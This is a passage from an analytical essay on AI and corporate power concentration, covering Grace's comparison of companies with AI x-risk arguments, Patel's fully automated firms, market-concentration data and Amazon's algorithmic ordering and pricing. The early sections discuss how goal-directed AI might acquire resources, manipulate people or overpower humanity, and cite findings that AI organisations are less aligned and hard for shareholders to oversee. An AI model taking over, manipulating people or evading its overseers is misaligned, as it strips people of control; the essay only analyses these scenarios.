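Companies also pass up opportunities that a single-minded agent would take. An outsider can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it could put them in prison or because they are tired of long hours, and the company's expected profit doesn't make up for either. It would be surprising if a firm run by people never missed such opportunities, but a firm that often misses them could still be run by an AI that isn't very capable.

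These limits apply to companies that rely on human thinking. If Microsoft had to win a game of Go today, it would run a program that plays better than any person. A firm can keep its human directors and still escape some of the limits by buying software.

### Does the argument for AI catastrophe also apply to companies?

If companies are already powerful agents whose goals differ from ours, why haven't they destroyed us? Grace (2022) uses this question in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to challenge a standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. She replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the argument to see whether it still leads to disaster.

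The argument's first premise is that a superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful to the people who build them, training may produce them by accident, and there are theoretical reasons to expect a system with some goals to become more consistent in pursuing them. Companies also benefit from pursuing goals. Machine-learning training doesn't produce companies, so a few parts of the argument don't apply to them, but Grace thought those parts weren't essential.

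The next step in the argument is that the outcomes these systems pursue will be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, and nobody knows a reliable way to give a system the goal they intend. It seems easy, however, to find goals that are useful for a while and then deadly. Grace's example is an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue, which might serve the company until the AI had enough influence to harm society openly. The same reasoning applies if the company itself has that objective.

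Finally, the argument claims that AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future. They might destroy humanity quickly with superior technology and strategy, or gradually acquire power and resources because they are more intelligent than people. Companies can also do things that no individual can, and some have become very rich.

Together, these claims imply that companies will probably destroy us or take over. Grace thinks companies cause real problems, but not ones we generally regard as existentially deadly, so she concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations". Someone might say that companies are safe because they consist of people who can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. Grace answers that the argument for AI risk should then mention those features and show that AI systems lack them.

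Defenders of the argument reply that companies and AI systems differ mainly in how far their power can grow. On their view, a company has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its goals, and coordinating them is hard. Developers, they argue, can keep building more capable AI systems until some of them could overpower everyone else.

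Companies are goal-directed, but only in a weak sense. Grace distinguishes systems that always do whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences from systems that push toward an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A company that passes up a good deal because its chief executive is tired is the second, weaker kind. She argues that firms may also prefer weakly goal-directed AI systems, because these are less likely to surprise their users. Her critics answer that such systems could drive a car but could not reliably achieve goals that nobody has achieved before, because doing so requires finding new methods, many of which would include acquiring resources or manipulating people.

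The claim that the goals are catastrophic doesn't hold for companies. A company's goals can differ from the public's, and some companies have done great harm for profit, as tobacco companies did. But their directors and staff would object to a plan that killed them and their families. An AI system has no such people inside it, so the claim could still hold for AI. Whether it does depends on how closely a system learns the goals that people try to teach it. Grace thinks it may learn them quite closely, while her critics worry that systems will learn to produce results that merely look good to people.

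The claim about taking control doesn't hold for companies as we know them, because they face rivals, customers and governments with equal or greater power. Whether it holds for AI is unresolved, partly because the level of ability needed for a takeover isn't fixed. People may use other AI systems to defend themselves, and an AI may gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, so a comparison with powerful human organisations should include them. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. This record gives some support to both sides. It also suggests that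 companies may be relatively harmless partly because governments stop them from becoming more dangerous, for instance by not letting them own nuclear weapons.

Grace's critics mean their argument to cover people and AI working together as well as AI alone, which includes a company that uses AI. Such a company might start with all the limits that make ordinary companies safe, then remove them one at a time because each removal is profitable. Its staff could become too few to refuse an order, and its departments could coordinate easily.

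### Companies whose staff can be copied

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a possible future company in which AI systems that can do almost anything a person can do hold every job, including management. Patel thinks people who ask only how intelligent these systems will be overlook the advantages of being digital.

The main difference is that an AI can be copied. A company that wants a million excellent engineers today has to find and train them, and there aren't that many. If one of its engineers were an AI, the company could make as many copies as its computing power allowed, each with the same skills and experience. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They could review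 every piece of code and answer every customer according to a single vision.

Patel expects this to remove the principal-agent problem inside the company, in which employees pursue something other than what their employer wants. A central AI would also learn from everything its copies saw, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on summaries. Successful companies could also reproduce. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that they consist of people, who can't be copied.

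Patel expects these companies to be much larger than today's. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because dealing with people inside a firm can be cheaper than bargaining with outsiders each time. If internal dealings become much cheaper, firms should grow. But Patel doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because a firm still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are working. Without that check, its internal goals could drift away from what anyone outside wants to buy.

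Most of this is conjecture, and Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that it roughly describes how such companies will work. People can copy software exactly, along with its skills, but it is a guess that AI systems will be able to do nearly every job, that a central system could absorb what its copies learn with almost nothing lost, and that the resulting companies would outcompete others.

The harmony among copies is also a guess, and there is some evidence that organising AI systems changes how they behave. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with an AI consultancy and an AI software team built on the same underlying model, in which agents had different roles, communicated and worked toward a common goal. The organisations were more effective but less aligned, meaning that they kept less closely to the standards of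 behaviour published by the model's developer. This shows that one can't predict how an organisation of copies will behave just by studying one copy, but it doesn't refute Patel, because agents can break a developer's standards while loyally serving their organisation.

In a footnote, Patel adds that the principal-agent problem would get worse in one place, between the AI systems that run the company and its shareholders. The systems would have complete information about the company, while the shareholders would have no more than they do now. If so, a fully automated company could be unusually united but also unusually hard to supervise from outside. It would still be a case of delegated concentration, rather than AI-directed, if the shareholders chose its aims and could change them, although they might find it hard to tell whether their changes had worked.

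### Marks that an assessor could look for

The table below lists five signs that might help tell whether people or AI systems run a firm. The entries are expectations drawn from the arguments above, not measurements. The signs concern who makes decisions, so they can't distinguish delegated concentration from AI-directed concentration. Two AI-run firms could look the same on all five even if one served its owners and the other didn't.

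To measure a firm's speed, an assessor should look at problems new to the firm. A retailer can change millions of prices overnight because people set up the pricing model in advance, just as Target's managers planned for shoplifters. It would be more revealing if the retailer redesigned its whole supply chain within an hour of an unexpected port closure, before any manager had heard the news.

Companies run by people also keep the same priorities when leaders leave, so persistence alone doesn't show that an AI is in control. Kuipers thought that a company's checks and balances usually stop even a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities. The assessor should compare the effect of replacing the firm's executives with the effect of replacing its main planning model. If the strategy changes only with the new model, the model probably influences it more than the executives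 do.

The presence or absence of disagreement can be a misleading sign of whether people or an AI run a firm. A domineering founder can make a firm of people look united, and an AI-run firm could produce records of debates that never affected a decision. Resignations and lawsuits are better evidence of disagreement than meeting minutes, because the people involved have to give something up.

Some differences between a large company and a capable AI will fade sooner than others. A firm can work faster and copy much of its workforce by buying AI services, so speed and copying will soon do little to distinguish a capable AI from the technology companies that people suspect most. Firms that need people to drive lorries or repair machines should depend on willing employees for longer, but only until they can replace them. Those employees may also carry out a plan without knowing who made it.

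| Mark | Firm run by people | Firm run by AI | How the mark fades as people adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of decision | New problems wait for people to meet and agree | The firm responds to new problems before anyone could have discussed them | Software does the analysis, and only the final approval still takes human time |
| Copying of staff | Growth waits for hiring and training, and new teams vary in quality | The firm adds equally skilled workers as fast as it can get computing power | Any firm can rent many copies of an AI system for the jobs it does well |
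| Dependence on willing employees | A strike or a refusal can stop a plan | Planning and office work continue, though people who do physical work can still refuse | Fewer employees hold jobs in which a refusal would stop anything |
| Internal disagreement | Factions form, people resign, and decisions show signs of compromise | Copies of one system mostly work toward the same aims | Managers who consult the same model bring similar advice to meetings |
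| Persistence after leaders change | New leaders can change the firm's course, though its procedures resist them | The course survives new executives but changes with a new model | New leaders inherit forecasts and objectives in software and may leave them alone |

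## Measuring concentration and AI's part in it

Market shares are the usual starting point for checking whether a firm has gained control over resources. But economists summarise them in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls.

### Market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, in percent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. A monopoly would give 10,000, and ten equal firms would give 1,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more, so a firm with 40 percent of the market has four times the share of a firm with 10 percent but adds sixteen times as much to the index.

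A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest firms, usually the top four. It can be calculated without knowing the sales of every small firm, but it can miss large differences in how the top firms divide the market. In the example, it is 100 percent both before and after the merger. It would also be 100 percent if one firm had 97 percent of the market and three others had 1 percent each.

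Both measures depend on how the market is defined. A retailer with 20 percent of national household goods sales might have 2 percent of all retail sales and 70 percent of kettle sales in one town. Neither measure shows how easily a new competitor could enter the market, or how much data and computing power a firm controls but does not sell.

In US retail, the average share held by an industry's four largest firms rose by 18.9 percentage points between 1997 and 2017, according to Federal Reserve (2023) figures that give more weight to industries with larger sales. The rise was 11.7 points in wholesale trade, 8.8 in information (the sector that includes software and telecoms) and only 1.5 in manufacturing, while the average fell in health care.

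Others see no general trend. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), a think-tank report, finds that the top four firms had at least 80 percent of sales in 42 of 889 industries in 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, 52 percent of industries became more concentrated and 48 percent less. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* puts the average top-four share at 35.0 percent in 2002, 36.8 percent in 2007 and 34.7 percent in 2022. But among industries with data for both 2002 and 2022, the share rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, so the flat average partly reflects changes in the list of industries.

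These findings are compatible, because much of the increase in the Federal Reserve's figures may have come before 2007, and a few very large industries can raise a sales-weighted average. An assessor can fairly conclude that retail and wholesale became much more concentrated, and that the typical American industry has changed little since 2007.

None of these figures can show how recent AI has affected concentration. The Federal Reserve points out that the government publishes concentration data only twice a decade and with a long delay. The newest data cover 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year.

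### Local and national markets

Suppose ten towns each have one independent shop, and all the shops are the same size. The HHI is 10,000 in every town and 1,000 for the country. A national chain then opens in each town and takes half the sales. The HHI falls to 5,000 in every town, because shoppers now have two shops instead of one. It rises to 2,750 for the country, because one firm now has 50 percent of sales and ten have 5 percent each.

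Something like this may have happened in much of the American economy. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) includes the abstract of a study by C. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang. They found that since 1994 concentration had fallen in narrowly defined product markets, both nationally and locally, but had risen across broader sectors. They suggest that it became cheaper for efficient firms to expand into each other's home markets. They still classed 42.2 percent of their industries as highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines, a far higher proportion than ITIF found using a different threshold and different market boundaries.

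Economists had already found a similar split by location. BloombergQuint's *Monopolists Hit a Wall in Local Markets* describes work by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter, who confirmed that national concentration was rising in almost every industry but did not find the same pattern in ZIP codes and counties. Retail may be an exception. Using product-level census data on all US retailers, Smith and Ocampo (2025) found in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* that local and national concentration rose together. Most of the national increase came from chains entering new places, though growing shares within local markets became more important over time.

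Local figures are better for judging whether shoppers have a choice, but national figures matter more for the claim that AI is concentrating power. Even when a chain competes hard in every town, a few people or a piece of software at its head office can still decide what shops across the country stock.

### A century of growing firms

Large American companies were increasing their share of the economy long before AI could have been the cause. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. The tax authority doesn't release data on individual firms, but its reports list how many corporations fall into each size band and what they own, sell and earn. Kwon and colleagues used these bands to estimate how much the largest corporations held.

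"100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration" shows that the top 1 percent of US corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by the 2010s. The share of the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Sales and income also became more concentrated. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In manufacturing, the hundred largest firms' share of assets rose from about 20 percent in 1909 to over 50 percent in the 1970s.

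The top 1 percent's share can rise just because many tiny firms open, since more firms then count as part of the top 1 percent. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compared the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent and measured the share held by a fixed number of large firms, with similar results. They don't claim that large firms gained power over prices. Profit as a share of sales had no long-run trend, which suggests that many of these firms grew large without becoming unusually profitable.

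This history makes the claim about AI harder to prove. If a firm's share grew in the 2020s about as fast as large firms' shares grew in the 1960s, AI is not needed to explain the growth. Stronger evidence would be growth that is faster than the old trend or in different industries. But computers may have contributed to the old trend. An earlier draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2021), reported that concentration rose in the periods and industries in which firms invested heavily in research and information technology.

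### Markups

A *markup* is the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If a kettle costs the retailer €25 to supply and sells for €30, the markup is 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2, or 20 percent above cost. A high markup may mean that customers have nowhere else to buy, which market share alone can't show.

Firms don't publish their marginal costs, so *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates markups from company accounts, assuming that each firm keeps its costs as low as it can. The formula divides sales by the cost of goods sold, then multiplies the result by the percentage rise in output when the firm spends 1 percent more on those goods. For example, if output rises by 0.85 percent, and sales are €150 million against costs of €100 million, the markup is 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275. Any mistake about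 which costs to include makes the estimated markup wrong.

"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) concludes that the average markup of publicly traded US firms rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup didn't change. A small group of firms raised theirs sharply, and sales moved from firms with low markups to firms with high ones.

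A high markup doesn't always mean high profit. A company that spends a billion euros writing a program and almost nothing on each extra copy will show a very high markup even if it only breaks even. De Loecker and colleagues checked for this and found that overhead rose from 15 to 21 percent of total costs, but markups rose by more, and the average profit rate went from about 1 to 8 percent of sales. The starting year makes that increase look somewhat larger, because Kwon and colleagues' longer series shows profitability declining from the 1940s until the 1980s and rising only slightly after that.

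The most serious criticism concerns missing data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment that shares the article's title, showed that the code behind the results dropped 27 percent of the available observations, mostly from firms that didn't report overhead separately. The article didn't mention this. With those firms restored, the average markup still reached a similar level by 2016, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. Without finance, it rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

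Even the increase in finance is partly an artifact of how the database records interest. It counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest the lender pays as a cost. As a result, the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rises from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual pharmaceutical firms explained the difference. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same result, which is a strong answer. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, still finds that markups have risen, largely because sales have moved between firms.

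Benkard and colleagues also found that business had shifted toward high-markup firms, although the average firm's own markup had fallen. This shift matters more to the question of concentrated power than the disputed average does, but it doesn't show whether those firms deserved their gains. *Rising Market Power*, a survey of studies of individual industries, attributes most long-run change to advances in technology, but AI was little used in most of the decades it covers. Markups can also rise without any change in market shares, for instance if competitors' pricing algorithms learn to avoid undercutting each other.

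### The largest technology firms in late 2026

Official statistics are years out of date, so anyone assessing the companies people suspect most has to use spending and share prices. *Amazon, Microsoft und Nvidia*, an October 2026 article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, reported analysts' estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would together invest about $772 billion that year. *Off the Rails*, a late November 2026 article in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, put the companies' own guidance at more than $760 billion. For comparison, Germany's federal, state and local governments together made fixed investments of about $171 billion in 2025, though companies and governments define investment differently.

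The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the United States would spend $10.3 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 percent of national income a year. Railway building took 2.24 percent a year between 1870 and 1890. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, which reports the estimate, argues that costs on this scale shut out all but the best-financed companies.

Capital spending doesn't show what share of the world's AI computing power a company controls. Some of Amazon's money goes into warehouses, different chips do different amounts of work per dollar, and the owner of a chip often rents it to someone else. In October 2025 Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, and by April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said it was using more than a million of them. Amazon owns the chips, but Anthropic decides what they compute for as long as its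 contract lasts, so which company is credited with this computing power depends on whether a ranking counts ownership or use.

The 50 largest firms in the US information sector made $1.3 trillion of the sector's $2.2 trillion in sales in 2022, or 59 percent, according to the Census Bureau. The concentration is more striking in stock-market value. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) put the seven largest technology stocks at about 35 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in July 2026. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, was worth about $5.4 trillion in October.

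A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can change without any change in what the company controls. By late November chip stocks were about 40 percent below their June peak, but the number of chip factories had not fallen by 40 percent.

Ownership links between firms make all of these measures harder to interpret. Sharma describes how Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. An HHI would treat Amazon and Anthropic as separate companies, although Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The stake also added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, because accounting rules let Amazon report the rising value of the shares as income.

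The largest technology firms therefore pass the first check on spending and market value, but they haven't clearly won the market for AI models. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes fierce competition between developers with very similar products, with some developers offering discounts of up to 75 percent in the summer of 2026.

### Selling AI and using AI

Nvidia has grown because other companies want its chips. Its sales would be just as high if its staff made every decision without AI, so those sales don't show whether AI is good at running a company or acquiring resources. The same is true of a cloud provider that rents computing power to AI developers. Evidence of AI-assisted concentration has to come from what firms gain by using AI.

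Many large firms do both. Amazon's cloud division had sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, about 18 percent of the company's $716.9 billion total. Some of the cloud sales came from renting computing power to AI developers, and the forecasting and recommendation software in Amazon's shops presumably contributed to the other 82 percent. The published totals don't separate either amount.

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure what firms gain from using AI, though it covers an earlier generation of the technology. It uses résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many people with AI skills each US firm employed between 2010 and 2018. Firms that increased their share of AI staff by one standard deviation more than others had roughly 20 percent more sales growth over the eight years. They also grew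 faster in employment and market value, mainly by developing new products. Firms that were already large gained the most, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

Fast-growing firms may hire AI specialists because they can afford to, in which case growth would cause the hiring. Babina and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. Some of these universities turned out to be strong in AI, which made it easier for their usual recruiters to hire AI graduates, whatever those firms' prospects. Firms with this advantage grew faster. The method works only if universities strong in AI didn't also help their recruiters in other ways, such as by producing better managers.

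This evidence fits AI-assisted concentration better than the other readings, because the firms were hiring people to build and run the systems. It is not evidence about whether AI systems choose a firm's direction. The data also end in 2018, before companies could rent a capable language model without hiring a specialist. Cheap access could help small firms catch up, or it could help large firms more because they have more data and more tasks to automate.

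### Why AI might favour large firms

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect AI to favour large firms. It starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer will be disappointed if the peppermint ice cream runs out. Head office doesn't know this, and the shopkeeper couldn't write down everything she knows.

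Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply this argument to the ownership of shops. A café manager who owns her café can keep earning from her knowledge of the neighbourhood even if she falls out with the chain, so she has a strong reason to learn what her customers like. If the chain owns the café, she has less reason to. As long as her knowledge can't be transferred to anyone else, it is more efficient for her to own the café.

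AI changes this in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that head office can copy, for instance by finding patterns in every till receipt, and it lets head office process far more of this data at once. Head office can then coordinate decisions that affect each other, such as which shop should get the last pallet of ice cream in a heatwave.

Their model gives a condition under which central ownership is certain to produce more value:

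λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of shops and K is the number that head office can properly keep track of. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The manager's independence, α, is the fraction of that value she could achieve without head office.

Suppose a hypothetical chain has 100 shops and α is one half. If head office can keep track of only 20 shops, the condition holds only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than about 7.6. If software lets it track 80, a factor of about 1.9 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still be better when it fails.

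The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support in retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms investing more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

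Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary computing. It makes the mechanism believable, but it also shows that retailers could centralise without modern AI, so a chain that centralises today may be continuing what Walmart started. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated.

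Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work the other way. AI may handle common cases well but fail in rare ones, where a person on the spot still knows more. Laws may require a human decision or limit the pooling of data. Fast local reactions may matter more in a turbulent market. AI can also spread knowledge outward from the centre, so an independent café could rent a model that forecasts demand as well as a chain's head office does. They think centralisation will usually still prevail where decisions depend heavily on each other. That seems plausible for deliveries and stock, but less so for a restaurant whose customers come for the owner's cooking.

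The theory does not specify whether people or software make the decisions once they reach head office, so it fits both AI-assisted and delegated concentration.

### Adoption without much visible profit

If AI were already making large firms much better at gaining resources, more of them should be reporting higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent.

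This counts against the idea that AI is enriching companies in general. It is weaker evidence against concentration, because power can concentrate even if only a few companies gain. The share could stay at 37 percent while the gains of the most successful firms multiplied. Managers may also overestimate or underestimate what AI did for their profits. An assessor would learn more from the size of the effect at each firm, and from whether the largest firms gained most.

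Software developers are a good test because they adopted AI early and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Much of the gap between coding and releases can arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding is a third of the work in producing a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The other two thirds, such as testing and deciding what to build, take as long as before. The total time falls to 2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.79 of what it was, so the team can produce only about 27 percent more releases.

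The downloads matter most, because a company gains power only if people use what it makes. If every software firm produces 30 percent more and customers want no more software than before, the extra releases mostly compete with each other. A firm could still pull ahead if it removed the remaining bottlenecks before its rivals did, perhaps by handing testing and product decisions to AI as well.

### Other reasons large firms grow

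A firm that uses AI heavily and grows quickly may be growing for other reasons. Many online services have *network effects*, which means each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Buyers go to the marketplace with the most sellers, and sellers go where the buyers are, so a small early lead can become a very large one. Customers may also stay because leaving is expensive, for example if a business has built all its software on one company's cloud. Google and Facebook became dominant in search and social media well before the current wave of AI.

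Takeovers raise a firm's market share immediately. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that purchases made to enlarge a company that a private-equity fund already owned rose from 43 percent of all US buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 percent in 2020. These purchases have reached businesses such as opticians and car washes, where few people would attribute consolidation to AI.

Cheap capital helps firms that are already strong. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, gives Microsoft its highest rating, one step above the US government's. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* cites the economist Dean Baker as saying that CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computing power, was paying 16 percent interest on its long-term debt. If that is right, Microsoft could borrow much more cheaply to build the same data centre, even if both companies ran it equally well.

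Investors' expectations can bring a company resources too. Sharma gives the example of Allbirds, which made wool trainers. In April 2026 it sold its shoe brand for $39 million, renamed itself NewBird AI and promised to rent out AI chips. Its shares rose 350 percent in a week, before AI could have improved the business. A company can use expensive shares to buy competitors and pay engineers, so expectations of AI's success can concentrate resources even if the success never comes.

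Firms may also benefit from weak antitrust enforcement, or from favourable rules that they lobbied for. An assessor can rarely measure every cause exactly but can often put an upper limit on AI's contribution. Suppose the retailer's national share rose by 15 percentage points, of which 7 came from buying two competitors and 5 from new warehouses built with cheap loans. AI can then account for at most the remaining 3 points, and some of those may be due to better products or luck.

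The retailer could narrow this further by comparing regions. If it introduced its forecasting software in the north two years before the south, and the northern regions gained an extra percentage point during those two years, the software probably caused some of that gain. The comparison would mislead if managers had started in the north because business there was already improving, so choosing the order by lottery would give much better evidence.

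The causes can also work together. If the retailer used the software to choose the two takeover targets, or to persuade the bank that the warehouses would pay for themselves, AI contributed to growth that this calculation attributes to takeovers and loans. The assessor should then ask what the retailer would have done without the software. If the finance director already wanted to buy the same two competitors, the software made no difference to the takeovers.

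### How a bust could make the largest firms larger

AI might concentrate power even if it falls short of expectations. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Nineteenth-century railway companies laid track well ahead of demand, mostly with borrowed money, and many failed after the Panic of 1873, but their track remained. Data centres would also outlast the companies that built them, and a buyer with cash could get them cheaply, although chips become obsolete much faster than rails. Amazon made a profit of about $77.7 billion in 2025, so it could survive a few bad years that would bankrupt a developer that depends on new investment.

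Suppose total sales halve in the earlier market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The two smallest firms fail, and the largest buys both and keeps their customers. The shares become 70 and 30 percent, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to 4,900 + 900 = 5,800. The largest firm now sells less than before the crash (35 percent of the old total instead of 40), but its only remaining rival is much smaller.

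The giants might not fare so well, because they own shares in the AI developers and are counting on them as customers. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public listed $657 billion in infrastructure deals, $498 billion of which it can't cancel. If a customer with commitments like these failed, its suppliers could be left with half-empty data centres. The same article reports that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more in one quarter than its business brought in, so even a very profitable firm may have less spare cash than its earnings suggest.

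Governments could also change the outcome. Asad Ramzanali, a technology-policy researcher whom Justin Hendrix interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), sees a crash as an opportunity for reform and wants lawmakers to prepare now. They could, for example, stop the largest firms from buying failed competitors. If they don't, and Wheeler is right, the surviving firms' market shares will jump just after AI has earned less than investors hoped. An assessor will then have to attribute the jump to cheap takeovers.

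## Decisions that large firms have handed to algorithms

If AI did contribute to a firm's growth, the assessor next has to find out who makes the decisions that bring in resources. Firms rarely publish this, so most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, leaked documents and former employees. As a result, the best-documented cases tend to be ones that someone complained about.

In each case, we can ask what the software's objective was, who chose it, who could override the software, and who gained or lost, and how much. Some answers are more reliable than others. A regulator's allegation is one side's account, which a court may reject. A settlement ends a dispute, usually without any admission or a ruling on who was right. A finding is a conclusion a court or researcher has drawn from evidence.

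### Ordering stock at Amazon

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how many of a brand's products to buy, which warehouses to send them to and what to pay. In 2012 the company's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to make these decisions, according to *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract in TheWrap from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Ralf Herbrich, whom Amazon hired that year to direct machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon needed forecasts for 20 million. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the human staff.

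At first the work was AI-assisted, and the vendor managers saw the forecasts but made their own decisions. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and the software began placing orders itself. Senior leaders set targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system, which eventually covered forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning across the retail business. Suppliers who wanted to offer a short-term discount on the site stopped calling their manager and instead logged in to a portal, where software decided whether to accept the deal and how many units to buy.

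Managers could still override the software, but Amazon made this harder over time. For example, a manager could order more than the forecast suggested if a brand was about to advertise heavily. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reported that managers later had to justify such overrides, and that the push to automate made them reluctant to intervene. Kantrowitz adds that some interventions needed approval from the head of a product category.

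A low rate of overrides could therefore mean that the software was so good that managers seldom wanted to change its orders, or that they wanted to but didn't dare. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, gave some support to both explanations. She told Bloomberg, "It's a better model", but she told Kantrowitz that managers had lost much of their freedom to order. Amazon could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the orders that people changed sold better than the software's original orders would have.

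Amazon says on its website that the purpose was to move people to new products rather than cut jobs. Neither the company nor the journalists reported how much it saved. Ordering at Amazon is still a clear example of delegation, because the orders took effect without human involvement and the company's leaders had chosen this and set targets for it. They could presumably reverse it, but doing so would be increasingly difficult because the people who knew how to buy 20 million products by hand have moved on.

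### A pricing algorithm that managers could switch off

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has sued Amazon over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. Many online shops use software that copies a competitor's price. The FTC (2023) alleges that Amazon used Nessie to raise its own prices so that other shops' software would follow. If Amazon raised the price of a kettle from $30 to $33 and its rivals' software did the same, customers could not buy it for less elsewhere.

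Amazon calculated that Nessie earned it over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018, according to the complaint. Shoppers who paid the higher prices at the other shops would have lost additional money.

The complaint also alleges that managers turned the algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and paused it during the holiday season and the Prime Day sale, when the press was paying more attention. It says they ran it on twice as many products in January 2017 as before the holidays to make up for lost profit, and widened its use later that year to help close a projected $450 million shortfall. It also says that in January 2022, more than two years after the last pause, the head of Amazon's stores asked about turning on "[o]ur old friend Nessie" again.

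If this is true, it is unusually good evidence about who was in control, because the algorithm's activity kept changing with what the managers wanted. Amazon disputes the algorithm's alleged purpose. Courthouse News quotes the company as saying that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, that it "didn't work as intended", and that Amazon scrapped it years ago. On both accounts, people chose what the algorithm was for and stopped it, so the verdict will hardly affect the question of who was deciding.

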